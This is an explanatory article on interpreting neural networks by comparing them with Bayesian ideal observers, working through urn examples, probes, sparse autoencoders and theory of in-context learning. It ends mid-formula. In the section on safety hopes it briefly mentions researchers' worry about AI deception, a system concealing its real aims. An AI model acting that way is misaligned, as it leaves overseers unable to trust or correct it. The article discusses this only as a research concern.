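# Using Bayesian and generative models to interpret neural networks

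## Generative models, Bayes' rule and networks that predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm sets the weights by running the function on many examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. People design the algorithm, but it produces millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can read from them directly what the network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to understand networks better, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what networks do and what people understand about how they do it.

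One approach to interpreting a neural network starts from the data instead of the weights. A researcher writes down a probabilistic model of how the training data are generated, works out the best possible predictions under that model, and compares the network with them. The comparison may cover only the network's outputs, or also its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The approach works best when researchers have generated the data themselves by a known process, since nobody knows the exact process that produces English prose or photographs.

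### Two urns

A generative model is a recipe for producing data, with probabilities attached to each step. For example, urn A holds 80% red balls and urn B holds 30%, and the rest are blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws balls from it, putting each ball back before drawing the next. An onlooker sees the colors but not the urn. The choice of urn is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that affects the data but that the onlooker does not observe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives a richer example, a generative model of human behavior in which a person first selects a goal and then acts on it. The goal is a latent variable that others infer from the person's actions.

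Before any draw, the probability of urn A is 1/2. This is the prior. Now suppose that the first two balls are red. The likelihood of an urn is the probability that these draws would have had if that urn were the one in use: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for A, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for B. Bayes' rule multiplies each urn's prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

P(A | red, red) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.64 / 0.73 ≈ 0.877

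The vertical bar means "given". The result, 0.877, is the posterior for urn A, which is its probability after the onlooker has seen the data. The equal priors cancel here, but unequal priors can change the result a good deal. If the coin were biased so that urn A came up only one time in ten, the same two red balls would give A a posterior of 0.44, and B would still be more probable.

The probability that the third ball is red is 0.8 if the urn is A and 0.3 if it is B. Weighting these by the onlooker's posterior gives 0.877 × 0.8 + 0.123 × 0.3 ≈ 0.738. This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over the possible values of the latent variable. Picking the likelier urn and answering 0.8 would ignore the 12% chance that the urn is B.

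| Draws so far | Posterior for urn A | Probability that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| red | 0.727 | 0.664 |
| red, red | 0.877 | 0.738 |
| red, red, blue | 0.670 | 0.635 |

An ideal observer is a predictor that has the correct recipe and applies Bayes' rule without error. The last column lists its predictions. It has no access to the hidden urn and is often wrong about the next ball. It is ideal only in the sense that no predictor with the same information could do better on average. When researchers compare a trained network with the exact consequences of a generative model, that generative model is the reference model.

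### Training a network to predict

Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words and for the urns would be just "red" and "blue". It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs at each position a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the sequence to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately.

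Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another. On urn sequences, it would output 0.664 after any red ball, regardless of how many red balls came before. To output 0.738 after two reds, the network needs attention to use the earlier draw as well.

Training pushes the output probabilities toward the data by penalizing the network with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the network gives red a probability of 0.738 and the ball is red, the loss is −ln 0.738 ≈ 0.30. If the ball is blue, the loss is −ln 0.262 ≈ 1.34. A confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The losses along a sequence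 add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the whole sequence, so training for low log loss amounts to making the observed data as probable as possible. Over many sequences from a fixed recipe, the posterior predictive achieves the lowest average loss, so a network might come to resemble the ideal observer without anyone building Bayes' rule into it.

Even the ideal observer pays something. After two reds its average loss on the third ball is about 0.575 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is the natural one), because the draw really is uncertain. A raw loss figure therefore reveals little about how good a predictor is. The informative quantity is the excess over the ideal observer's loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures it:

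KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p is the correct distribution, q is the network's, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so some researchers use a symmetrized version that combines both directions.

These divergences are often small. After two reds, an overconfident predictor that treats the likelier urn as certain gives 0.8, for an average loss of 0.586 nats and a divergence of 0.011 nats from the ideal. The transformer with no layers uses only half of the evidence and gives 0.664, for a divergence of 0.013 nats. Since predictors can be wrong in quite different ways and still have a low average divergence, it helps to look at individual predictions as well.

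### Reading a network's activations

Two networks can also make the same predictions in different ways. One might track the probability of each urn as the balls are drawn, while another might store an answer for every short sequence. We have to look at the activations to tell them apart.

In a transformer, the natural place to look is the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence that begins as the token's vector. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match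 would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a quantity such as the probability of urn A might lie along any direction.

Researchers use a linear probe to find such a direction. They run the network on many sequences, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear map from the activation vector to a quantity of interest, here the posterior for urn A, without changing the network's weights. If the map is also accurate on sequences not used to fit it, the quantity is linearly decodable from that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017, who trained simple classifiers on successive layers to see how the available information changed with depth. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used the same kind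 of linear map to recover an ideal observer's posterior over the hidden state of a changing process.

The urns show two known weaknesses of probes. The logarithm of the odds for urn A is a weighted count in which each red ball adds 0.98 and each blue ball subtracts 1.25, and the posterior is a curved function of that count. So even if a linear probe could recover the log-odds perfectly from a network, a linear probe for the posterior would still be somewhat off. The same problem occurs in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites experiments on language models in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones, across several languages. Probes can also err in the opposite direction. A network that only counted red and blue balls would pass a probe test for the log-odds, because in this task the counts and the log-odds carry the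 same information.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has located and measure whether the network's behavior changes. High probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the task. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a quantity is present, but showing that the network relies on it requires an intervention like this one.

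Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need a target that the researcher has picked in advance. It is a second, smaller model that the researcher trains on the activations of the network under study. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a form that first computes a list of coefficients f = σ(Wx + b) from an activation vector x, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with f as the weights. The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions, and training favors solutions in which only a few coefficients are active at once. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognize.

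Researchers disagree about how far to trust these dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, in practice, separate training runs can produce different dictionaries, which cannot all be the true list of the network's variables. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks. This is relevant to comparisons with a reference model, where a plain probe is usually more direct because the researcher already knows which quantity to look for.

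### Three uses of the word "Bayesian"

Papers on neural networks use "Bayesian" for three different things, and the literature is hard to follow without separating them.

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the spread of the resulting predictions indicates how uncertain the network's output is (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*). Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes on this and related methods, wants models that can output the equivalent of "I don't know" when an input lies outside anything in their training data. Engineers build in this kind of uncertainty deliberately, and it is not the subject here.

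People also call an ordinary network Bayesian when its outputs agree with Bayes' rule. Each weight in such a network is a single fixed number, so if the network answers 0.738 after two red balls, the uncertainty in that answer is about the urn, not the weights. Calling this network Bayesian is a claim about its behavior, which may match Bayes' rule closely, roughly or not at all. Some agreement is expected. OECS notes that a network that does well at inference from limited data is probably approximating Bayesian inference, since Bayes' rule gives the optimal solution. It is harder to determine how good the approximation is, where it breaks down, and which prior it corresponds to.

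Finally, a researcher can write down a Bayesian model to compare a network with. This model is separate from the network, and the researcher need not believe that the network works the same way. Psychologists have long compared people with Bayesian models like this. Experiments in the 1960s, which OECS summarizes, found that people revised their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes but more slowly. Researchers had to calculate the Bayesian answer first to see this difference. They often use Bayesian models in the same way to test whether a network's outputs match Bayes' rule, and the rest of this discussion is about that use.

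Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ran such a test on a larger version of the urn game. They generated a fixed set of urns with random proportions of several kinds of ball and trained transformers on sequences of draws from them. They also wrote down two reference models that differ only in the prior. One puts all its prior probability on the urns in the training set, while the other spreads it over every possible mixture of balls, as if each sequence came from a new urn.

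In the two-urn game, after two red balls, the prior that allows only urns A and B gives a probability of 0.738 for another red, and the prior that treats every proportion of red as equally likely gives 0.75. These predictions are almost the same, but after ten reds in a row they are 0.80 and 0.92. Comparing a network with a reference model can therefore distinguish between candidate priors only on sequences where their predictions differ. A network can match Bayes' rule under one prior but not under another.

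Wurgaft and colleagues measured the symmetrized KL divergence between each transformer's predictions and those of the two reference models. The transformers behaved as though only the training urns existed when there were few of them, and as though any urn were possible when there were many. At intermediate numbers, their predictions were closer to those of the broad-prior model early in training and closer to those of the narrow-prior model later.

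## The case for an explicit probabilistic model as a reference, and the case against

Wurgaft and colleagues could tell which prior a transformer's predictions resembled because they had written down the candidate priors first. The general argument for working this way has four premises:

1. Training rewards a network for predicting well.
2. Predicting structured data well requires inferring the hidden causes behind the data.
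3. When researchers know the generative model, they can calculate the best possible inference.
4. The calculation therefore indicates what to look for in the network, and departures from it are informative.

The premises hold up well for small artificial tasks and less well for realistic data.

### Rational analysis and Marr's levels

Cognitive scientists made this argument about people long before anyone applied it to language models. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the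 physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the total, whatever machinery is inside.

For the two urns, the computational-level account is Bayes' rule with a prior of 1/2. A running tally of the log-odds and a stored table of answers are different algorithms that would both fit this account. The implementation would be a particular set of weights and attention layers. A Bayesian model describes the ideal solution, and a neural network is a mechanism that may approximate it, so they are not rival explanations of the same thing.

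The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a research method around 1990 and called it rational analysis. The researcher specifies the task and the environment, works out the best behavior, and compares it with what people do. The specification is hard to get right because nobody knows exactly which problems evolution and experience have shaped people to solve. Ku and colleagues point out that this is easier for language models, because engineers wrote down the training objective.

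Their main example is work by McCoy and colleagues, who predicted from the objective of next-token prediction that a language model should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4 (2023) behaved as they predicted. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. This prediction required no access to GPT-4's weights, but for the same reason it reveals little about the mechanism.

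*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) extends the point to systems of rules such as grammars and programming languages. If a network approximates one of these systems, knowing which one helps explain the network's behavior, even if nothing inside the network looks like a rule.

### How well the premises hold

Training on log loss rewards good prediction by construction, but a network may not reach the optimum. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, note that a transformer equals the posterior predictive only in an ideal limit of sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. The reward is also weak for rare sequences, because they contribute little to the average loss. Twenty blue balls in a row occur in about one two-urn game in 2,500. The ideal observer then gives red a probability of 0.30, while someone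 who thought every proportion of red equally likely would give 0.045. A network that gave 0.045 after this sequence would add only about 0.00014 nats to its average loss on the next ball. Most deployed language models are also trained further on other objectives, so log loss is only part of what shaped them.

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, founders of the research organization Simplex, give the clearest defense of the premise about hidden causes in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the prediction of random processes, holds that a predictor can safely treat two pasts as the same only if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future. Riechers cites a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that a predictor that is optimal at every next token is also optimal about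 the whole future.

Suppose a process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a predictor that discarded the first bit would predict the second just as well, but it could only guess the third. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for tracking information that doesn't help predict the very next token.

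It rewards only distinctions that eventually matter, though. If the urn game had a third urn, C, with the same 80% red as urn A, no sequence of draws could tell A from C, so representing them separately wouldn't improve a network's predictions. More awkwardly, different recipes can produce exactly the same data. One recipe is an urn whose proportion of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Another is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball and gains an extra ball of the drawn color after each draw. The two assign the same probability to any given sequence of draws. After two reds, for example, both give red a probability of 3/4. But only the first has a hidden cause, its proportion of red. An onlooker can work out the contents of Pólya's urn from the draws. Shai similarly points out that infinitely many hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes by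 fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step, can generate the same data.

The premise is therefore too strong. To predict well, a network must keep whatever information the past provides about the future. Ku and colleagues make the more careful claim that, for some datasets, a posterior over hypotheses about the generating process can summarize the past in this way. Other summaries may also work.

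Calculating the best inference is easy for two urns but quickly becomes hard as hidden causes are added. Thirty causes that are each either present or absent have more than a billion combinations, and exact inference must consider them all unless the model has structure that simplifies the calculation. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) give the example of smell in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. People have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and can recognize thousands of odors, and exact inference for an arbitrary pattern of receptor activity is intractable. For ordinary language, researchers don't even have a generative model to start from. Shai adds that the smallest generative model of all internet text would have a structure far larger than the residual stream of any existing network. A language model must therefore compress that structure,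 and in 2024 Shai and Riechers did not yet know what the best compression would look like.

The last premise, which Ku and colleagues argue for, is that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show where an explanation at the algorithmic level is needed. For example, the transformers that predicted as though any urn were possible had been trained only on urns from a fixed set, so the best predictor for their training data would have allowed for no others. Aswadi and colleagues describe this behavior as a departure from the optimum, and identifying it as one required calculating the optimum first.

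A network can depart from the reference model because, for example, it was trained too little, it is too small, or the reference model is wrong. Researchers who generated the data themselves can rule out a wrong model of the data, but for natural data a wrong model is often the most likely explanation.

### What safety researchers hope to gain

People have argued for years about whether language models have "world models" or understand anything, and Shai complains that they often talk past each other. He and Riechers want to replace the question with one that has a definite answer. They start with a known process, derive the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to its hidden states, and check whether a network trained on the process represents these probabilities, which they call beliefs. A claim about what a network believes is then a claim about particular numbers, and an experiment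 can show it to be false.

Shai and Riechers see several uses for this in AI safety. Researchers have no good way to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are for real networks. A network trained on a known process could serve as a benchmark. Shai also hopes that a better account of what a capability is would lead to better tests for dangerous ones, and that an account of a network's internal structure would help predict its behavior on inputs unlike its training data. Riechers emphasizes the more basic use of informing decisions. People give probabilities of catastrophe from AI without an agreed list of possible outcomes, and he thinks better understanding would improve decisions even if it revealed no technical fix. The theory also does not depend on the transformer design, so it could still apply if other designs replace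 transformers.

These are mostly hopes. Shai says applying the theory to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work, and Riechers does not present the theory as a complete answer to interpretability.

Some safety researchers doubt that Bayesian ideas bear on the central problems at all. An advanced AI system may be a patchwork of many learned parts, and the whole might not be nearly Bayesian even if each part were at its own task. These researchers worry most about failures such as deception, where a system conceals its real aims, and a theory of optimal prediction offers little insight into aims.

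This doubt applies most directly to proposals to build AI systems with Bayesian methods. People who doubt those proposals can consistently support using a Bayesian model to interpret an ordinary network. The point about aims still applies, though, because a reference model of a data source gives researchers a standard for what a network should infer about that source, but not for what it should do with the inference. Computational mechanics has a version for systems that act as well as predict, but Riechers calls it preliminary, and he and Shai had not applied it to neural networks at the time of the interview.

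### Readable names and readable structure

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth disputes the assumption, often made by researchers, that a probabilistic model is easier to understand than a neural network. His example is a small Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability for every combination of its causes. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The mathematics would be identical if the variables had random strings for names, or if the same diagram described how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth concludes that the net seems clear mostly because of its labels. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world, and this is no easier for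 an unlabeled Bayes net than for an unlabeled neural network.

Several replies to the essay accept the point about labels but not the whole conclusion. One is about size. A probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either one.

Another reply comes from a commenter who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write generative models as computer programs. The commenter notes that modelers choose the building blocks, so a program learned from those blocks can have parts that people can follow even if its variables have meaningless names. The commenter cites large models that people understand in pieces, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, but acknowledges that people designed those models and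 that methods for producing such programs automatically are still at an early stage. A skeptic in the same discussion worries that a program that modeled the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than the small examples in the literature, and that its parts would no longer be readable.

The most relevant reply is that it would be a great advance to look inside a neural network and find a recognizable algorithm for Bayesian inference running on a huge Bayes net. Even if the Bayes net were unreadable, researchers would know what kind of computation the network was performing.

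I think Wentworth's objection has much less force against a reference model for artificial data.

The label "urn A" refers there to the urn that the researcher's own program picked. The objection still applies to natural data. If a researcher fits a model with hidden variables to newspaper articles and names one of them "topic", the name is a guess that needs its own evidence.

### Priors that can fit anything

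The most developed criticism comes from psychology. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, criticize "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the practice of explaining behavior by optimal inference while neglecting psychological mechanisms. They prefer a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines optimal inference with mechanisms. Chater, Oaksford and Tenenbaum, among others, replied that no such fundamentalists existed, and that Bayesian researchers already cared about algorithms and compared rival models.

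Another objection, made by Bowers and Davis in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, is that Bayesian modelers can adjust their assumptions after seeing the data until almost any behavior counts as optimal. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that favors slow speeds and has more influence when the visual evidence is poor, though they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other experimenters then found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that the Bayesian model could fit this result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

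The urns show how easy this is. Suppose a network gives red a probability of only 0.40 after two reds, where the ideal observer gives 0.738. A defender of the Bayesian account could say that the network is perfectly Bayesian but started with a prior of 3.4% for urn A, which reproduces the 0.40. However, that prior also implies a probability of 0.317 before any draw and 0.62 after four reds. The defender cannot adjust these separately, so we can test the prior against the network's other answers.

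The claim that a network is Bayesian can be tested even if any prior is allowed. Under any prior over urns, Bayes' rule gives a red ball followed by a blue one the same probability as a blue followed by a red. In the two-urn game, both probabilities are 0.185. If a network's predictions imply different probabilities for the two orders, no prior over urns can account for them. De Finetti proved the converse, which Aswadi and colleagues use. If order never affects the probability of a sequence of any length, then some prior over urns reproduces the predictions exactly. "Bayesian under some prior" is therefore a meaningful claim here, but a much weaker one than "Bayesian under the prior that generated the data".

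Griffiths and colleagues defend the psychologists' practice by distinguishing a framework from a model. Experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model, while the Bayesian framework, like any other, is judged by whether it keeps producing useful models. They also argue that neural network models of the mind have just as many adjustable choices, though these are less visible, and that researchers can measure priors independently. For instance, in a study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from real data on the quantities involved.

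In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) still objected that a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well, and that any sensible strategy will produce behavior close to the optimum. They had never claimed that Bayesian models had more free parameters than others. A Bayesian model would impress them if it made a novel prediction that non-Bayesian models miss.

Research on networks can meet this standard more easily than research on people. When researchers generate the training data, they fix the prior before training the network. They can also compare the network with simple non-Bayesian predictors, using test sequences for which these predictors and the Bayesian model give different predictions. Testing an account under many conditions also makes it harder to tailor to the results. Wurgaft and colleagues tested a Bayesian account of when transformers switch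 between the narrow and the broad prior in three kinds of task, across 72 grids of training conditions with 11 training runs each, and found that it predicted the transformers' behavior well throughout. For a language model trained on ordinary text, though, nobody knows the correct prior, and a researcher who infers one from the model's answers is open to the original criticism.

### Four claims about a network

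The psychologists also disagreed about what a match with a Bayesian model shows. Griffiths and colleagues say a match does not imply that people carry out Bayesian calculations. They describe an algorithm that stores past events and recalls those that resemble the present one. Someone playing the urn game this way would remember earlier games that began with two reds and report how often the third ball was red. After enough games, the answer would be close to 0.738, even though the player never used a prior, likelihood or posterior.

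For neural networks, it helps to separate four claims, each of which needs evidence that the previous one does not provide:

1. The network's outputs match those of the ideal observer.
2. The posterior implied by its outputs matches the correct posterior.
3. A probe can read the posterior from its activations.
4. The network uses the posterior to compute its predictions.

Different posteriors can give the same next prediction, so matching outputs do not guarantee a matching posterior. Suppose balls are drawn with replacement from an urn. One observer is certain that the urn is half red and half blue, while another thinks it is equally likely to be all red or all blue. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the next ball is red. But the first gives a probability of 0.5 that the next two balls are the same color, while the second is certain they are.

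Aswadi and colleagues use this by having the transformer continue the sequence. For sequences of zeros and ones, they give it a prompt, let it generate a long continuation, and record the proportion of ones in the whole sequence. The spread of this proportion over many repetitions approximates the posterior implied by the transformer's outputs, and an empty prompt gives the implied prior. They tested this on a transformer trained with every proportion of ones equally likely. Both the recovered prior and the posterior after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros were close to the exact answers. The method assumes that order does not matter in the sequences the transformer generates, which may be only roughly true. It also uses only outputs, so a network that worked like the player with a long memory could pass this test.

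Probes examine a network's internal activations, but a successful probe may reveal little about what the network has computed. The raw inputs already contain all the information needed to calculate the posterior, so a powerful enough probe can extract it from a layer that merely copies them. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of treating successful decoding as proof that a layer represents the posterior. Earlier researchers had trained a network to combine two noisy cues, frozen it, and attached its hidden layer to a new network that received a third cue. The combined network performed optimally, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented a posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a layer that only passed the two cues along would do equally well.

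A stricter proposed test uses one set of probes to recover the posterior and another to recover the inputs. A layer that has turned its inputs into a posterior should have discarded any information about them that the posterior does not depend on. Small networks trained to combine cues, to estimate the sum of two hidden quantities, and to track a quantity that changes over time failed this test. Their hidden layers held recoded inputs instead of a compact posterior, contrary to earlier claims about the same kinds of network.

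The test may be too strict in some cases, since information that the current task does not need can still be useful to a network. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker category, in which a linear probe can read the posterior from a layer that also holds other information. Passing either version would not show that later layers use the posterior.

An intervention can test that directly. After two reds, a researcher could alter the activations so that the posterior they encode for urn A drops from 0.877 to 0.5, leaving everything else unchanged. If the network computes its prediction from this posterior, the predicted probability of red should fall from 0.738 to 0.55. This test would not show how the network arrives at the posterior. Riechers told Filan that he and Shai had found the beliefs in their transformers but not yet the circuit that updates them.

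## What theory says about training and Bayesian prediction

A few lines of algebra prove that the ideal observer's predictions have the lowest possible log loss. It is much harder to prove that training brings a network to those predictions. Papers on the subject contain three kinds of theorem, which are easy to confuse:

- An optimality theorem shows that the loss is lowest at the Bayesian answer.
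- A construction shows that some setting of a network's weights computes that answer.
- A training theorem shows that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, finds such a setting.

An optimality theorem can hold for a network too small to compute the Bayesian answer, and a construction can use weights that training would never reach.

### Why log loss favors the posterior predictive

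Consider all the training sequences that begin in the same way, and let p(x) be the probability that x comes next. If the network gives x the probability q(x), its average loss at that point is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that remains for any predictor. The second is the KL divergence from p to q. The network can change only the divergence, so the average loss is lowest when q equals p.

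When the sequences come from a generative model, p is the posterior predictive. We can see why by counting outcomes in 10,000 urn games, about 5,000 with each urn. The first two balls are red in about 3,200 games with urn A and 450 with urn B. The third ball is also red in about 2,560 of those urn A games and 135 of those urn B games. So it is red in 2,695 of the 3,650 games that begin with two reds, a fraction of 0.738. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. Here, most games with urn B are excluded because they seldom begin with two reds.

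After two reds, even the ideal observer has an expected loss of 0.575 nats on the next draw, which is the entropy. Assuming the urn is A and predicting red with probability 0.8 raises the expected loss to 0.586 nats, and the extra 0.011 is the divergence.

Ortega and colleagues also bound how much the ideal observer loses by not knowing the urn. The observer gives any sequence at least half the probability it has under the correct urn. Its total loss is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than that of someone who knows the urn, however long the game. If the correct hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,000, the bound is 6.9 nats. A poor prior thus adds little loss per ball in a long game, so training has little effect on how a network weighs its hypotheses late in a sequence.

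### When the conditions fail

The argument that training leads to the Bayesian answer depends on four conditions. The training sequences must come from the stated prior, there must be enough of them, the network must have the capacity to compute the answer, and training must reach the minimum.

Suppose first that the prior is wrong, and urn A is used in only one training game in ten. The best prediction after two reds is then 0.521. A network that learned this would be an ideal observer of its training games, but in games where a fair coin picks the urn, it would lose about 0.10 nats on the third ball, nine times as much as the predictor that answers 0.8. The theorem also gives no guarantee about sequences that never occur in training. Ortega and colleagues mention sequences longer than those in training as a particular risk.

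Predicting the observed frequencies gives the lowest training loss, but with too little data those frequencies may be far from p. If only five training games began with two reds and four of them continued with red, a prediction of 0.8 would give the lowest training loss. A large network can also memorize individual examples, as image models trained on small sets of pictures do.

More training data cannot remove the limits set by a model's capacity. For instance, the transformer with no layers can do no better than output 0.664 after any red. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Ahn and colleagues about a restricted transformer for linear regression problems. At its lowest loss, this transformer performs a single step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, with some directions rescaled. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews experiments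 in which high-capacity transformers matched the Bayes-optimal predictor on mixtures of tasks. The experimenters suspected that low-capacity transformers approximate this predictor by gradient descent.

The capacity a network needs depends on the data. An ideal observer of the urns needs only the numbers of red and blue balls drawn, not their order, so after ten draws it has to distinguish 11 cases instead of 1,024 sequences. Ortega and colleagues point out that without symmetries like this, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. They call the remaining condition, that training reaches the minimum, "a very strong assumption".

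### Two founding papers and their successors

Ortega and colleagues studied meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each urn game would be one task. They argued that a fully trained recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, performs Bayesian updates by changing its memory while its weights stay fixed.

Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a network of 20 memory cells trained on sequences of ten coin tosses, with a new random bias for each sequence. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal observer gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads followed by tails should leave the memory in the same state as tails followed by heads. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a grid much like the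 predicted one, though the comparison was only by eye. Ortega and colleagues also warned that log loss doesn't force a network to merge states that call for the same predictions. The optimality theorem constrains only a network's outputs, so different training runs can produce different memory states. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits Mikulik and colleagues with the first targeted comparison of such networks with exact Bayesian predictors, in 2020.

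Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied similar reasoning to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights. In their generative model, each document has a latent concept that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers this concept from a prompt giving the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

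A prompt doesn't look like a document. A biography would normally follow Einstein's nationality with his occupation, but the prompt jumps to Gandhi. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover this mismatch. Xie and colleagues proved that the most probable completion becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, provided that the correct concept is distinguishable from every other. To be distinguishable, the evidence for it within one example, measured as a KL divergence summed over the tokens, must exceed a penalty for the unnatural jumps between examples. If each token supplied 0.2 nats of evidence and the penalty were 1.5 nats, each example would need at least eight tokens.

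This theorem describes what an ideal observer of the documents would do with an unusual prompt. Xie and colleagues assumed that the language model fits its training distribution exactly. They also trained real networks on artificial documents with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or the prompts came from new concepts.

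Their results also show that a lower average loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Prompts are so unlike the training documents that two networks with nearly equal losses on documents can differ widely in their accuracy on prompts.

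Later researchers weakened these assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists Wies and colleagues and Wang and colleagues among those who relaxed the conditions of Xie's theorem. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, replaced the ideal limit with bounds for finite training data. They studied regression, where the network estimates an unknown function from noisy examples and pays the squared error. The average error splits into two parts:

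error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the ideal observer's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the examples, and it is the same for every network. If the task is to estimate the proportion of red balls in the urns example after seeing two reds, the posterior variance is 0.027, and a network that answers 0.8 adds a gap of 0.004.

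Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

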